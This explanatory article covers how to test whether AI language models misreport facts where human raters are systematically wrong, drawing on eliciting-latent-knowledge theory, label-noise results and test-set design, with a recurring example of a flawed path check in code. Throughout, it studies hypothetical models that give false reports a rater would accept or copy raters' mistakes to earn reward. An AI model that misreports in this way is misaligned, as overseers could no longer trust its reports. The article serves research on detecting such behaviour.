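# Testing whether AI models misreport where human raters go wrong

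## What the tests look for, and why rater mistakes matter

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments. People write sample answers, mark a model's answers right or wrong, or choose the better of two, and the model learns from their decisions. Because these people are sometimes mistaken, the model may learn to give the answer they would believe, even when it has worked out a different one. Researchers test for this by checking, item by item, whether a model's false answers are concentrated where the people were wrong.

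A model that judges code might be asked to check a function meant to open a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". The function uses a sensible-looking test that the file's full path begins with "/safedir". Paths into a neighbouring directory called "/safedir-old" also pass this test, so the function opens files it should refuse. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) shows ChatGPT making this mistake. Suppose that the engineers who labelled the model's training examples usually passed code with this flaw, and that the model answers "correct".

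The model may have missed the flaw, or it may have detected the flaw and answered as the engineers would have. The answer is the same word in both cases, so we can't tell from it which one happened. The evidence has to come from other things the model does with the same code, or from the pattern of its answers over many pieces of code.

A model's *report* is the answer it gives to a question of fact. The *rater* supplies the labels or rewards in training. Here the raters are the engineers, but in other cases the rater is a smaller model or a fixed rule. The path check is a *blind spot* of these engineers, a recognisable kind of item on which they are usually wrong. To show that they are wrong, we need a *gold label*, the best available true answer from a source independent of the rater. A gold label for the path check is easy to get by running the function on a file in "/safedir-old" and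 seeing whether the file opens.

A *misreport* is a false report on an item where separate evidence, a *knowledge check*, indicates that the model has the true answer. One such check is to ask the same model what the function does with a path into "/safedir-old". If the model predicts that the file opens, it has the fact that makes the report "correct" false. This check can mislead because the question points at the flaw, so a model can answer it correctly without having represented the flaw while judging the code.

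Many false reports have nothing to do with raters. In one experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer examined Python functions with bugs that only someone who knew the field's conventions would recognise. One function interpolated interest rates linearly where the convention is log-linear. In all five runs, the reviewer complained about a sorting assumption instead and declared the function correct, though it caught some of the other bugs every time. Nothing in the code indicates the convention, so the reviewer most likely did not notice the bug.

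### How rater mistakes reach the model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard training process. Developers take a model that only continues text and train it on questions with good answers. They then ask people which of several answers is better, and use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The main model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A newer stage of training replaces the learned score with a check that a program can run, for instance on the result of a mathematics problem.

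Lambert calls the reward in the standard recipe at best a proxy for what the developers want. If the engineers fail to mark down functions with the path flaw, the reward model learns to give those functions high scores, and the main model learns from those scores. A fixed rule can miss the flaw too. For example, software tests that never include a neighbouring directory give the flawed function full marks.

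Rater mistakes are common enough to matter. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, then gave the code to other contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than AI models did. The team's models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". So by 2024, models could already detect errors that their raters overlooked, which is a precondition for misreporting them.

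A model can learn to reproduce a human mistake only if the mistake is *systematic*, meaning that one could predict it from the item. If an engineer clicks the wrong button, the error is random, and nothing in the code would help a model reproduce it. Studies of code review suggest that a good part of human error is systematic. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through, all from Google's open-source Chromium OS project. Reviewers were better at catching defects that are visible in a few lines, such as a wrong buffer size. They were more likely to miss defects that show up only when the code runs, such as faulty checks on input, or that require an understanding of distant parts of the program. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on a dataset of security reviews, cites a study that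 similarly found that reviewers often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection, two attacks that use hostile input the program fails to block.

Paul and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separated the two groups of reviews by attributes such as the number of directories a change touched. Its AUROC was 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random item of one kind above a random item of the other, usually a true item above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Some of the attributes describe the reviewer rather than the code, and the researchers were surprised to find that people who had done more reviews missed more.

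### Direct translator and human simulator

The theoretical worry dates from 2021, when Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model to report what it knows about things that people cannot check. In their imaginary example, an AI controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people judge which predicted videos look good. Some series of actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the tampering somewhere, so it has latent knowledge that the people watching the video lack.

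An obvious remedy is to add a component that answers questions and train it on cases simple enough that people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly in hard cases. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two procedures would pass this training equally well. A *direct translator* translates what the model has worked out about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which review proposals for solving the problem, illustrate the difference with two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

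Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, apply the problem to code. An engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect, and some later snippets contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The paper calls the second procedure an *evaluation simulator*, because the rater need not be human. The table shows both procedures applied to the path check, along with a model that answers honestly but missed that one flaw.

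| Code | Gold label | Rater's label | Direct translator | Human simulator | Honest model that missed the path flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound function | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Function with a bug that the raters catch | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Function with the path flaw | incorrect | correct | incorrect | correct | correct |

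Every column is the same in the first two rows, so items like these can't separate the translator from the simulator, however many a test contains. Only *disagreement items*, on which the rater's label and the gold label differ, can do that. The last two columns agree in all three rows, so a test also needs a knowledge check to tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which is true, from an honest one, which states what the model itself considers most probable. The model in the last column is honest about the path flaw but not truthful.

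Disagreement items in the training data also matter because they can favour the simulator over the direct translator. Suppose the engineers label 10,000 snippets and wrongly pass 200 of them, all with the path flaw. A direct translator that detects the flaw contradicts the label 200 times, and training penalises it each time. The simulator copies the engineers' mistake and is not penalised. Christiano and colleagues observed that a simulator can copy any systematic error and so fit the data better than the translator. Friedl and colleagues later proved a formal version of this. If the 200 wrong labels had been random, the simulator would have had no pattern to copy and so no advantage.

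Christiano and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because they expected imperfect data to be easier to deal with than the case where the raters are always right and the two procedures fit equally well. They argued that if training has a built-in tendency towards the translator, a small enough number of wrong labels will not overturn it. They also suggested remedies, such as penalising an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong, or finding the few examples that tip a model towards simulation and relabelling those more carefully. Only experiments can show how many wrong labels it would take to overturn that tendency in a real model.

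This can happen only if a model's reports can differ from what it has worked out. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a case of this using a *probe*, a small classifier that reads an answer from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Their probe needs no labels. For each question, they write one statement that answers yes and one that answers no, and the probe assigns each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. They then adjust the probe to minimize (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which keeps the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half.

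The researchers then put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt didn't harm most of the other models' answers, though, and no rater was involved. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites this probing work among its evidence that the gap between translator and simulator is more than theoretical. That seems to go too far, because the probe shows that a model can hold information its answers lack, but not whether those answers are what a rater would have believed.

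There is also evidence that models' reports are usually good. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a single stated probability from the best models achieves more than 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many of the model's answers. If strong models misreport because of their raters, the misreports are probably concentrated in small groups of items, where an average over all items would hide them.

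### Two kinds of test

One way to test whether a model misreports where raters go wrong is to compare their errors. The experimenter collects items that have both a rater's label and a gold label, asks the model about each, and counts how many of its false reports are on items the rater got wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 functions, and the raters got 100 wrong and the model 50. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, about 5 functions would be in both, so an overlap of 40 would mean the errors are related.

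The cause could be the training labels, but it could as easily be the difficulty of the bugs. A bug that only shows up across distant parts of a program is hard for engineers to find and may be hard for the model too. A fair test compares the bugs raters missed with bugs of similar difficulty that they caught. A knowledge check must still establish that the model had the answer to the ones they missed.

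The other kind of test concerns *elicitation methods*, procedures meant to draw out a model's knowledge, such as fine-tuning, prompting or a probe. Many of these need labels from raters. A probe trained on the engineers' labels may learn to detect the model's representation of whether the code works, or it may learn to detect whatever in the activations predicts that an engineer will pass the code. Overall accuracy barely distinguishes the two, because they agree on nearly every function. The experimenter therefore measures performance separately on the functions the engineers labelled correctly and on those they labelled wrongly. If the wrong labels merely added noise, the probe should do somewhat worse on both groups. If it has learned to predict the engineers' judgments, it should do well on the functions they judged correctly and fail on those with the path flaw.

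AUROC is useful here because it can show a reversal. On disagreement items with yes-or-no labels, the gold label is always the opposite of the rater's, so an AUROC of 0.1 against the gold labels is an AUROC of 0.9 against the rater's. A probe with that score has learned the rater's view. This calculation requires mistakes in both directions, meaning that the raters passed some bad code and rejected some sound code. If the engineers only make mistakes by passing bad code, the experimenter has to rank the flawed functions they passed against sound ones. A probe that has learned the engineers' opinion then scores both groups alike and lands near 0.5, the same as a probe that has learned nothing. The experimenter can distinguish the two by testing them on bugs the engineers do catch, where only the first probe performs well.

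Both tests are more informative when the experimenter chooses which items get wrong labels. Raters' natural mistakes tend to fall on hard items, so it is difficult to tell whether a model gets those items wrong because of the labels or because they are hard. A *planted error*, a wrong label deliberately added to the training data, can go on an easy item that the model answered correctly before training. If the model then gets new items of that kind wrong, difficulty is a poor explanation. The experimenter would still have to show whether the model has the right answer or has unlearned it, and whether its false reports would follow the raters' blind spot if that moved.

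## State what each explanation predicts

Suppose the engineers passed a function with the path flaw, and a model trained on their labels also reports that it is correct. At least four explanations fit this one answer, but they predict different patterns over a large set of answers. An experimenter should write down the pattern each one predicts before running the test, because afterwards almost any overlap between the model's errors and the engineers' can look meaningful.

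### Four explanations of one false report

The most mundane explanation is *ignorance*. The model missed the flaw because of a gap in what it had learned, unrelated to the engineers. If so, its false reports should be no more common on items the engineers got wrong than on items they got right, and its wrong answers should be scattered. It should usually fail the knowledge check, unless the question reveals the flaw.

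Under *shared difficulty*, the bug is too hard for both the engineers and the model. Their errors overlap by more than chance, and both may choose the same tempting wrong answer. The engineers' labels don't cause this overlap, so a copy of the model that never saw them should fail on the same items. The overlap should also shrink towards chance when the experimenter compares items of equal difficulty.

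Under *learned mistakes*, the engineers kept passing code with the path flaw, and training on their labels taught the model to call such code correct. False reports should then be common across the kinds of item that the engineers usually got wrong, including easy ones, and the copy that never saw the labels should do better there. A knowledge check may or may not find the correct answer in the model, since training may change only what the model reports or may also damage what it had worked out. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) offers some support for the first possibility: probes could usually still read the true answer from models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. But those models made the errors only when the name was present, so their training kept the knowledge in use, which training on the engineers'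 labels alone might not do.

Finally, the model may have the true answer but give a false one because the rater will accept it. This is *answering to pass*. This explanation is plausible only where the true answer would score worse, for example where the model wrote the function itself and reporting the flaw would lower its reward. If it is right, false reports should depend on what the rater can catch, whether or not any training label of that kind was wrong.

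| Explanation | Where false reports fall | Which wrong answer | Knowledge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Unrelated to the rater's errors | Scattered | Usually fails |
| Shared difficulty | On hard items, with or without training on the rater's labels | Often the tempting answer that also misled the rater | Usually fails |
| Learned mistakes | On kinds of item that the rater mostly labelled wrong, easy ones included | The rater's usual wrong answer | Passes if training changed only the report, fails if it damaged the knowledge |
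| Answering to pass | Where the rater would accept a false answer and the true one would score worse, even if no training label of that kind was wrong | Any false answer the rater would accept | Passes |

One model can fit different rows on different items. A test therefore estimates how much of the false reporting each explanation accounts for.

The column on wrong answers is useless for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. To use it, an experimenter has to ask a more open question, such as which input makes the function fail. Suppose the engineers usually blame symbolic links, but would also accept an answer about file permissions because they rarely check either. A model that learned their mistakes should mostly name symbolic links, while one that answers to pass might name either. Shared difficulty could also lead a model to name symbolic links if that is the tempting answer,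 so the experimenter still needs to compare the model with a copy that never saw the labels. The experimenter can confidently separate learned mistakes from answering to pass only by changing what the rater can catch while keeping the training labels the same.

The knowledge check can draw on three conditions that Christiano and colleagues set for saying that a model gave a bad answer despite knowing better: the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. They suggest that the last condition most likely holds when a model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event occurred. The earlier question about a path into "/safedir-old" tests for this. Testing the first condition requires a separate question, such as whether a function that opens a forbidden file counts as incorrect.

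An experimenter could also ask the model how confident it is in its answer. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, models can often estimate whether their answers are right, and they get better at this with scale. But the engineers' labels may have distorted the model's stated confidence in the same way as its other reports.

### The one-half threshold

Learned mistakes lead to the most exact prediction about location, and it follows from how training on yes/no labels works. Take a kind of function that the model can recognise, and suppose the engineers labelled a share *r* of these functions "correct". The model gives "correct" a probability *p*, and the usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. Its average penalty on this kind is

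−*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *r*. With ample data, then, the model learns how often the engineers say "correct" about this kind of function. If all these functions are flawed and the engineers pass 30% of them, the model learns a probability of 0.3 and its best guess is "incorrect", which is true. Its best guess becomes false only when the engineers pass more than half.

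This is why we can learn so little from a rater's overall error rate. A rater might label 10,000 snippets and get 1,000 (10%) wrong. The table shows what happens when these errors fall at random within one recognisable kind of snippet, and how this changes with the number of snippets of that kind. It assumes that the model can tell sound code from flawed code.

| Size of the kind that holds all 1,000 wrong labels | Share of the kind labelled wrong | Model's best guess on that kind | Snippets with a false best guess |
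|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (errors fully random) | 10% | True | 0 |
| 2,500 | 40% | True | 0 |
| 2,000 | 50% | Tie | Undetermined |
| 1,600 | 62.5% | False | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 100% | False | 1,000 |

If the rater's errors are random, the model's best guess is still true on every snippet, and the model ends up more accurate than its rater. If the rater is instead wrong about every snippet in one recognisable tenth of the set, the model's best guess is false on all of that tenth.

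The same result appears when we compare candidate models by how well they fit the labels. With 10% random errors, a model that is wrong on a share *R* of snippets disagrees with the labels on 0.9*R* + 0.1(1 − *R*) = 0.1 + 0.8*R* of them, so the model that is always right fits best, disagreeing on only 10%. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents the general result that random errors leave the expected ranking of candidates unchanged. If the errors instead fill one particular tenth of the snippets, the human simulator fits best.

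In the row with 1,600 snippets, the model gives more false answers than there are wrong labels. The rater labelled 600 of those snippets correctly, but most labels on that kind of snippet were wrong, and the model follows the majority, so it gets those 600 wrong too. Diochnos analyses an extreme case in which an adversary flips just over half the labels in chosen groups of items and the learner has to give one answer per group. The adversary can then make the learner wrong on almost twice as many items as there are wrong labels. Learned mistakes should therefore follow the kind of item more closely than they follow individual labels. An experimenter who counts only items that both rater and model got wrong would miss the model's errors on those 600 snippets.

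These counts also assume that the model gives its best guess. If it instead samples answers from the probabilities it learned, it will be false on about 1,000 snippets in every row, because those probabilities match the rater's error rates. Recording the probabilities themselves is therefore better. They can also show the influence of the labels below the threshold. On the kind with 40% wrong labels, for example, the model's best guess is true, but it gives the false answer a probability of 0.4.

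### When the threshold moves

The threshold of one half depends on the model being able to see whether the code is correct. In general, let *q* be the probability that the code is correct given everything the model can see, *a* the share of sound code that the engineers wrongly reject, and *b* the share of flawed code that they wrongly pass. The probability of the label "correct" is then (1 − *a*)*q* + *b*(1 − *q*). If the model can see that the code is flawed, *q* is 0 and this probability is *b*, which gives the threshold of one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived this formula and proved that, even when the model is uncertain, the engineers' errors do not change the best yes/no answer if they are equally likely to err in either direction on any given item and the error rate on every item is below one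 half.

Engineers who mostly err by passing bad code don't meet this condition. Suppose the model gives a function a 40% chance of being correct, and the engineers never reject sound code but pass 30% of flawed code. The label will be "correct" with probability 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The model learns to answer "correct" where its honest answer would be "incorrect", although the engineers are wrong on only 18% of such functions. So false reports on items the model is unsure about can begin at error rates well below one-half. The one-half rule is a prediction about misreports, where the model has the answer.

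Errors that look random to a small model may follow a pattern that a larger one detects. For example, engineers may miss bugs whose cause lies in another file. With the same labels, the larger model's best guesses would then be false while the small model's stayed true. An experimenter who finds no pattern in the rater's mistakes therefore can't conclude that the model found none.

With more than two possible answers, the true answer remains the best guess as long as it is the most common label. How much error this allows depends on how the errors are spread. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) calculated that with ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, accuracy does not fall until 90% of labels are wrong. If the errors all go to one wrong answer, the limit can be as low as 50%.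 Experiments broadly agree. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that structured errors did little harm as long as the correct label stayed the most likely by a small margin. Oyen and colleagues found that errors concentrated in particular regions did damage at overall rates of only 10% to 20%.

The assumption of ample data matters near the threshold. Menon and colleagues showed that if the error rate reaches 45% on some items, a classifier's shortfall against the truth can be up to ten times its shortfall against the rater's labels. If the highest error rate is 10%, the factor is 1.25. A model that has learned the labels imperfectly might therefore give false answers on a kind of item that the rater mislabels 45% of the time, even though it would answer correctly if it had learned the labels perfectly. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022)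 gives a guarantee for deep networks, but only when the errors don't depend on the item and the network's estimates become exact as the data grow.

Once a blind spot is over the threshold, more data of the same sort will not fix it. If the engineers pass every function with the path flaw, their labels are the same as they would be if such functions were fine. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, concluded that when errors depend on the item, reliable learning requires either some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. A language model, however, also learned how file paths work from other text, so it could have the true answer despite the labels. The outcome may then depend on whether its training favours that knowledge or the labels.

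Finally, the threshold applies to models that learn to predict labels. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded whenever the rater approves its answer, so training favors the answer that is approved more often. Suppose the model has written a flawed function. The engineers approve 30% of its honest reports of the flaw, because they often can't confirm it, and 45% of its false reports that all is well. Training can therefore favor a false report even on items where the rater usually isn't fooled.

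### Two theorems about capable agents

Friedl and colleagues derived a similar condition for agents in general. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. Circles represent facts about the world, squares represent decisions and diamonds represent rewards. Arrows into a decision show what information the agent has when it decides. In the code example, the model's answer and the engineer's judgment both have arrows into the reward, which is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from whether the code works to the reward, so the truth can affect the reward only through the engineer's judgment. If the bug is subtle, the engineer has to infer the truth from other evidence.

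The diagram also represents changes in the situation, such as a batch of code with more subtle bugs, as changes to the probabilities at some of the nodes. An agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible average reward under every such change.

By Theorem 5.1, if the rater makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes are learnable if, for some question, the rater's most likely judgment differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent can see. For yes/no questions that the agent can settle, this again means that the rater errs more than half the time, so a blind spot where the rater errs 40% of the time is systematic but not learnable.

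In the proof, only a match with the rater's judgment earns reward, so the best answer is the judgment the rater is most likely to make. On the items in question, that answer differs from the most likely truth. To show that the agent is dishonest and not just mistaken, Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that does well under every change in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment. Such an agent has the true answer wherever its evidence settles the matter. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent has the true answer, which a knowledge check has to establish for a real model. It also doesn't distinguish learned mistakes from answering to pass, since it concerns which answer is optimal and not how the agent arrives at it.

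Theorem 5.2 deals with a rater who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest agent and a simulator then do equally well in training, so a training method that is indifferent between them may produce the simulator. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is. It still complicates the table of explanations, because a simulator that knows from other sources where engineers go wrong could give false reports in a blind spot that contributed no wrong labels. Such reports therefore don't suffice to show that a model is answering to pass. Stronger evidence of that would be a false answer that the rater would accept but would not have given.

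### What fails without the premises

Theorem 5.1 excludes a direct translator only because the translator earns less than the maximum possible reward. In the earlier example of 200 wrong labels among 10,000, a direct translator that is always right would still earn 98% of that maximum. Real training stops before reaching the maximum, so it could still produce a direct translator. The theorem doesn't specify how many wrong labels would be too many, but Christiano and colleagues offer one cautious bound. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest model, they consider an error rate well below one in 10,000 tolerable. At that rate, the training set would probably contain no errors, so the bound leaves open whether 200 would do harm.

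Theorem 5.2 depends instead on the training method being indifferent between agents that behave alike. It doesn't cover a method that prefers direct translators among such agents, for example by examining their internal workings. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from feedback on behaviour alone, but not every solution.

Both theorems also assume that the rater's judgment doesn't depend on the model's answer. In code review, the engineer often reads the model's explanation first, and a persuasive explanation can change what the engineer checks, so a model could create a blind spot as well as use an existing one. A test that fixes the rater's labels in advance would not detect blind spots the model creates.

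Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This is the premise most likely to cause trouble in an experiment. Without it, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. For instance, training on the engineers' labels might have led the model to use "correct" for code that passes the checks engineers usually run. It would then call the flawed function correct and also accurately predict that a file in "/safedir-old" will open. These two answers are consistent in the model's own terms, even though they look like a misreport. The experimenter can reduce the risk by also asking for the report in concrete terms, such as whether the function ever opens a file outside "/safedir". If the model answers that question truthfully, the problem is how it uses the word "correct".

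## Build a test set on which the rater's mistakes are known

To tell the four explanations apart, an experimenter needs each item's type, the rater's label, the gold label, and whether the model has the true answer. It makes sense to choose the rater first, because the rater's mistakes determine which gold labels, knowledge checks and controls the test needs.

### Choose where the mistakes come from

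The most realistic raters are people working under a time limit, whose labels the experimenter compares with those of experts who had longer. Their mistakes resemble the ones that get into real training data. But the experimenter can't choose where these mistakes fall and has to search the labels for blind spots, some of which will be due to chance. Suppose engineers label ten functions for each of 50 kinds of bug, and are wrong 30% of the time on every kind. Two or three kinds will still have at least six wrong labels out of ten, enough to pass the one-half threshold for a blind spot. To screen out these false blind spots, the experimenter can use half of the labels to pick out suspects and the other half to confirm them.

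A smaller model can replace the human raters and label thousands of items cheaply, making mistakes that nobody designed. However, it was probably trained on much of the same text as the model under test, so the two may share errors even before any training on labels. Its mistakes may also differ from those people make.

Labeling by a fixed wrong rule gives the experimenter the most control. The experimenter could label every function with the path flaw "correct" and label everything else truthfully. Every mistake is then known, and the experimenter can move the blind spot by changing the rule. But people are never this consistent, so a model probably learns the rule more easily than it would learn the engineers' habits. A positive result shows that a model can learn a rater's mistakes, but not that it learns them from ordinary human labels.

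Common misconceptions fall in between. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and about 100 questions for each that the character would answer wrongly. The true answers are easy to establish, and capable models can usually give them. But the misconceptions also appear often in training data, so models may repeat them without any influence from a rater, and few companies hire raters who hold such beliefs.

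Another option is to handicap a competent rater in a known way. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes this approach for images, where added noise can fill the gaps in a digit and give wrong labels a visible cause. With code, the experimenter could show engineers a function but withhold the list of directories on the machine. Engineers who don't know that "/safedir-old" exists are more likely to miss the path flaw, so the experimenter knows in advance where they will probably make mistakes.

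A fixed rule is probably the best place to start. If a model doesn't pick up a simple, perfectly consistent mistake, there is little reason to pay for thousands of human labels to see whether it picks up a subtler one.

### How people's labelling mistakes arise

An experimenter who uses human raters has to check whether their mistakes form blind spots at all. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of mistakes. An item may be hard for everyone, a person may lack some expertise, and anyone may be tired or distracted at a given moment. To measure these influences, the researchers used a dataset in which four people judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other. They estimated that an item one standard deviation harder than average has about 2.1 times the odds of a wrong label, while a one-standard-deviation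 difference multiplies the odds by about 1.35 for people and 1.25 for moments.

If several engineers label each function, a majority vote removes many of the mistakes that come from one person or one moment, but it keeps the ones that most engineers make on the same function. The resulting labels contain fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes is likely to be systematic.

Mistakes that recur on the same items are not necessarily predictable. In Chew and colleagues' data, sentence length and the overlap in wording between the two sentences barely predicted mistakes. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but the researchers had identified ambiguity from the labels themselves, so it could not be used for prediction. Mistakes were much more predictable in the code reviews that Paul and colleagues studied. An experimenter should therefore measure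 predictability for the task at hand by training a classifier to predict the rater's mistakes and testing it on new items.

Items like those in the sentence task are also unsuitable for testing misreports, because there may be no single fact to misreport. Chew and colleagues first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. When they instead counted a label as wrong if the person who gave it later rejected it, differences between items almost vanished and differences between people became large. They concluded that people were often reading the sentences differently, not simply making errors.

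Mistakes can also depend on which answer is true. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, analysed seven sets of yes/no labels from online workers, on tasks such as spotting a kind of bird in a photograph. In all seven, workers' accuracy depended on the true answer, and the median gap between a worker's accuracy on the two answers ranged from 6.5 to 41 percentage points across the sets. Items with the same true answer also differed in difficulty in four sets, while a model that treated them as equally hard fitted best in the other three.

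### Get gold labels that do not share the mistakes

More raters of the same sort can't supply the gold labels, because agreement between raters can't reveal a blind spot they share (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *DeepFact*).

Experts are not a safe source of correct labels either. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the false ones by altering sentences from real reports, for instance by reversing cause and effect. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. AI agents then challenged the labels with evidence, and experts judged each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9%, so about one label in eleven was still wrong.

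Published benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for measuring models, contain many errors too. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by experts. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumes an error rate of 10% to be cautious. According to the page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

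For code, running the program gives a reliable answer only if the tests are good. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming problems, are broken. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an earlier audit of 138 problems that a model had not consistently solved, of which 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests rejected working code because they required specific implementation details. These rates don't apply to all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because the auditors chose ones the model had trouble with.

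Even a few wrong gold labels can spoil a test, because they make up a larger share of the disagreement items, where the rater's answer differs from the gold label. Suppose that a rater is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes/no items, and that 3% of the gold labels are wrong, independently of the rater. Of the 900 items the rater got right, 27 have a wrong gold label and look like rater mistakes. Of the 100 the rater got wrong, 3 have a gold label that matches the rater's wrong answer, so they look correct. The other 97 and the 27 false mistakes make 124 disagreement items, and the rater was right on 22% of them. A direct translator that always gives the true answer agrees with the rater on those 27 items, so it appears to copy the rater's mistakes. If the gold labels are wrong as often as the rater, the rater was right on half of the disagreement items.

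*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers. On test items where the audit confirmed the label was wrong, models disagreed with the label 73% to 83% of the time, so the benchmark counted their better choices as errors.

Gold labels can also share the rater's mistakes, which is harder to notice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports three common faults across seven benchmarks. Some labels followed a mechanical rule rather than the quality of the answer, some repeated errors from an older dataset, and some items had no single best answer. One reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels detected, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them.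 If a model and a gold label inherit the same mistake, the test scores the model's false report as true.

Their method for finding wrong labels compares how 114 models of different ability answered each item. A label is suspect if stronger models match it less often than weaker ones do, the reverse of the usual pattern. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% were mislabelled, although that figure rests mostly on another AI model's judgement. Simple disagreement with the label is a much weaker sign of an error. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity questions, flagged a question only when at least half of the models chose the same answer against the gold label. Among the flagged questions it checked, the gold label was wrong on 23.8% and right on 65.4%. Neither method can find a wrong label that all the models have learned to agree with.

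Gold labels are safest when the experimenter inserts the error, because confirming a known error is much easier than looking for unknown ones. The experimenter takes a sound function, adds the path flaw, and runs both versions on a file in "/safedir-old" to confirm that only the altered one opens it. For items from other sources, someone should recheck by hand every item on which the rater and the gold label disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree. Checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that the two share.

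### Check what the model knows

The simplest knowledge check is to question the model before it trains on the rater's labels. Von Klinski and colleagues gave a model the neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant, sampled five answers to each question, and discarded questions on which its answer was false. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions gets all five answers right about 3% of the time, so about 31 of every 1,000 questions it knows nothing about will pass.

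A more serious weakness is that this check applies only to the untuned model, and training may change what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of a model trained to claim the sky is green. It might still believe that the sky is blue, sincerely believe that it is green, or produce the words as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to deceive or conceal something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting.

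The check can also remove the misreports the experimenter is looking for. A finished commercial model has already trained on human feedback, so its answers to neutral questions may contain misreports, and keeping only the questions it answers correctly would exclude them.

The experimenter can find out what the trained model knows by asking in another context. Cooney and colleagues trained models to treat every user as female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, one model used the feminine "contente", even though it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The translation is good evidence of what the model knows because the model used the user's gender to do a different task. Asking the model to predict whether a file in "/safedir-old" opens is a similar check for the path flaw.

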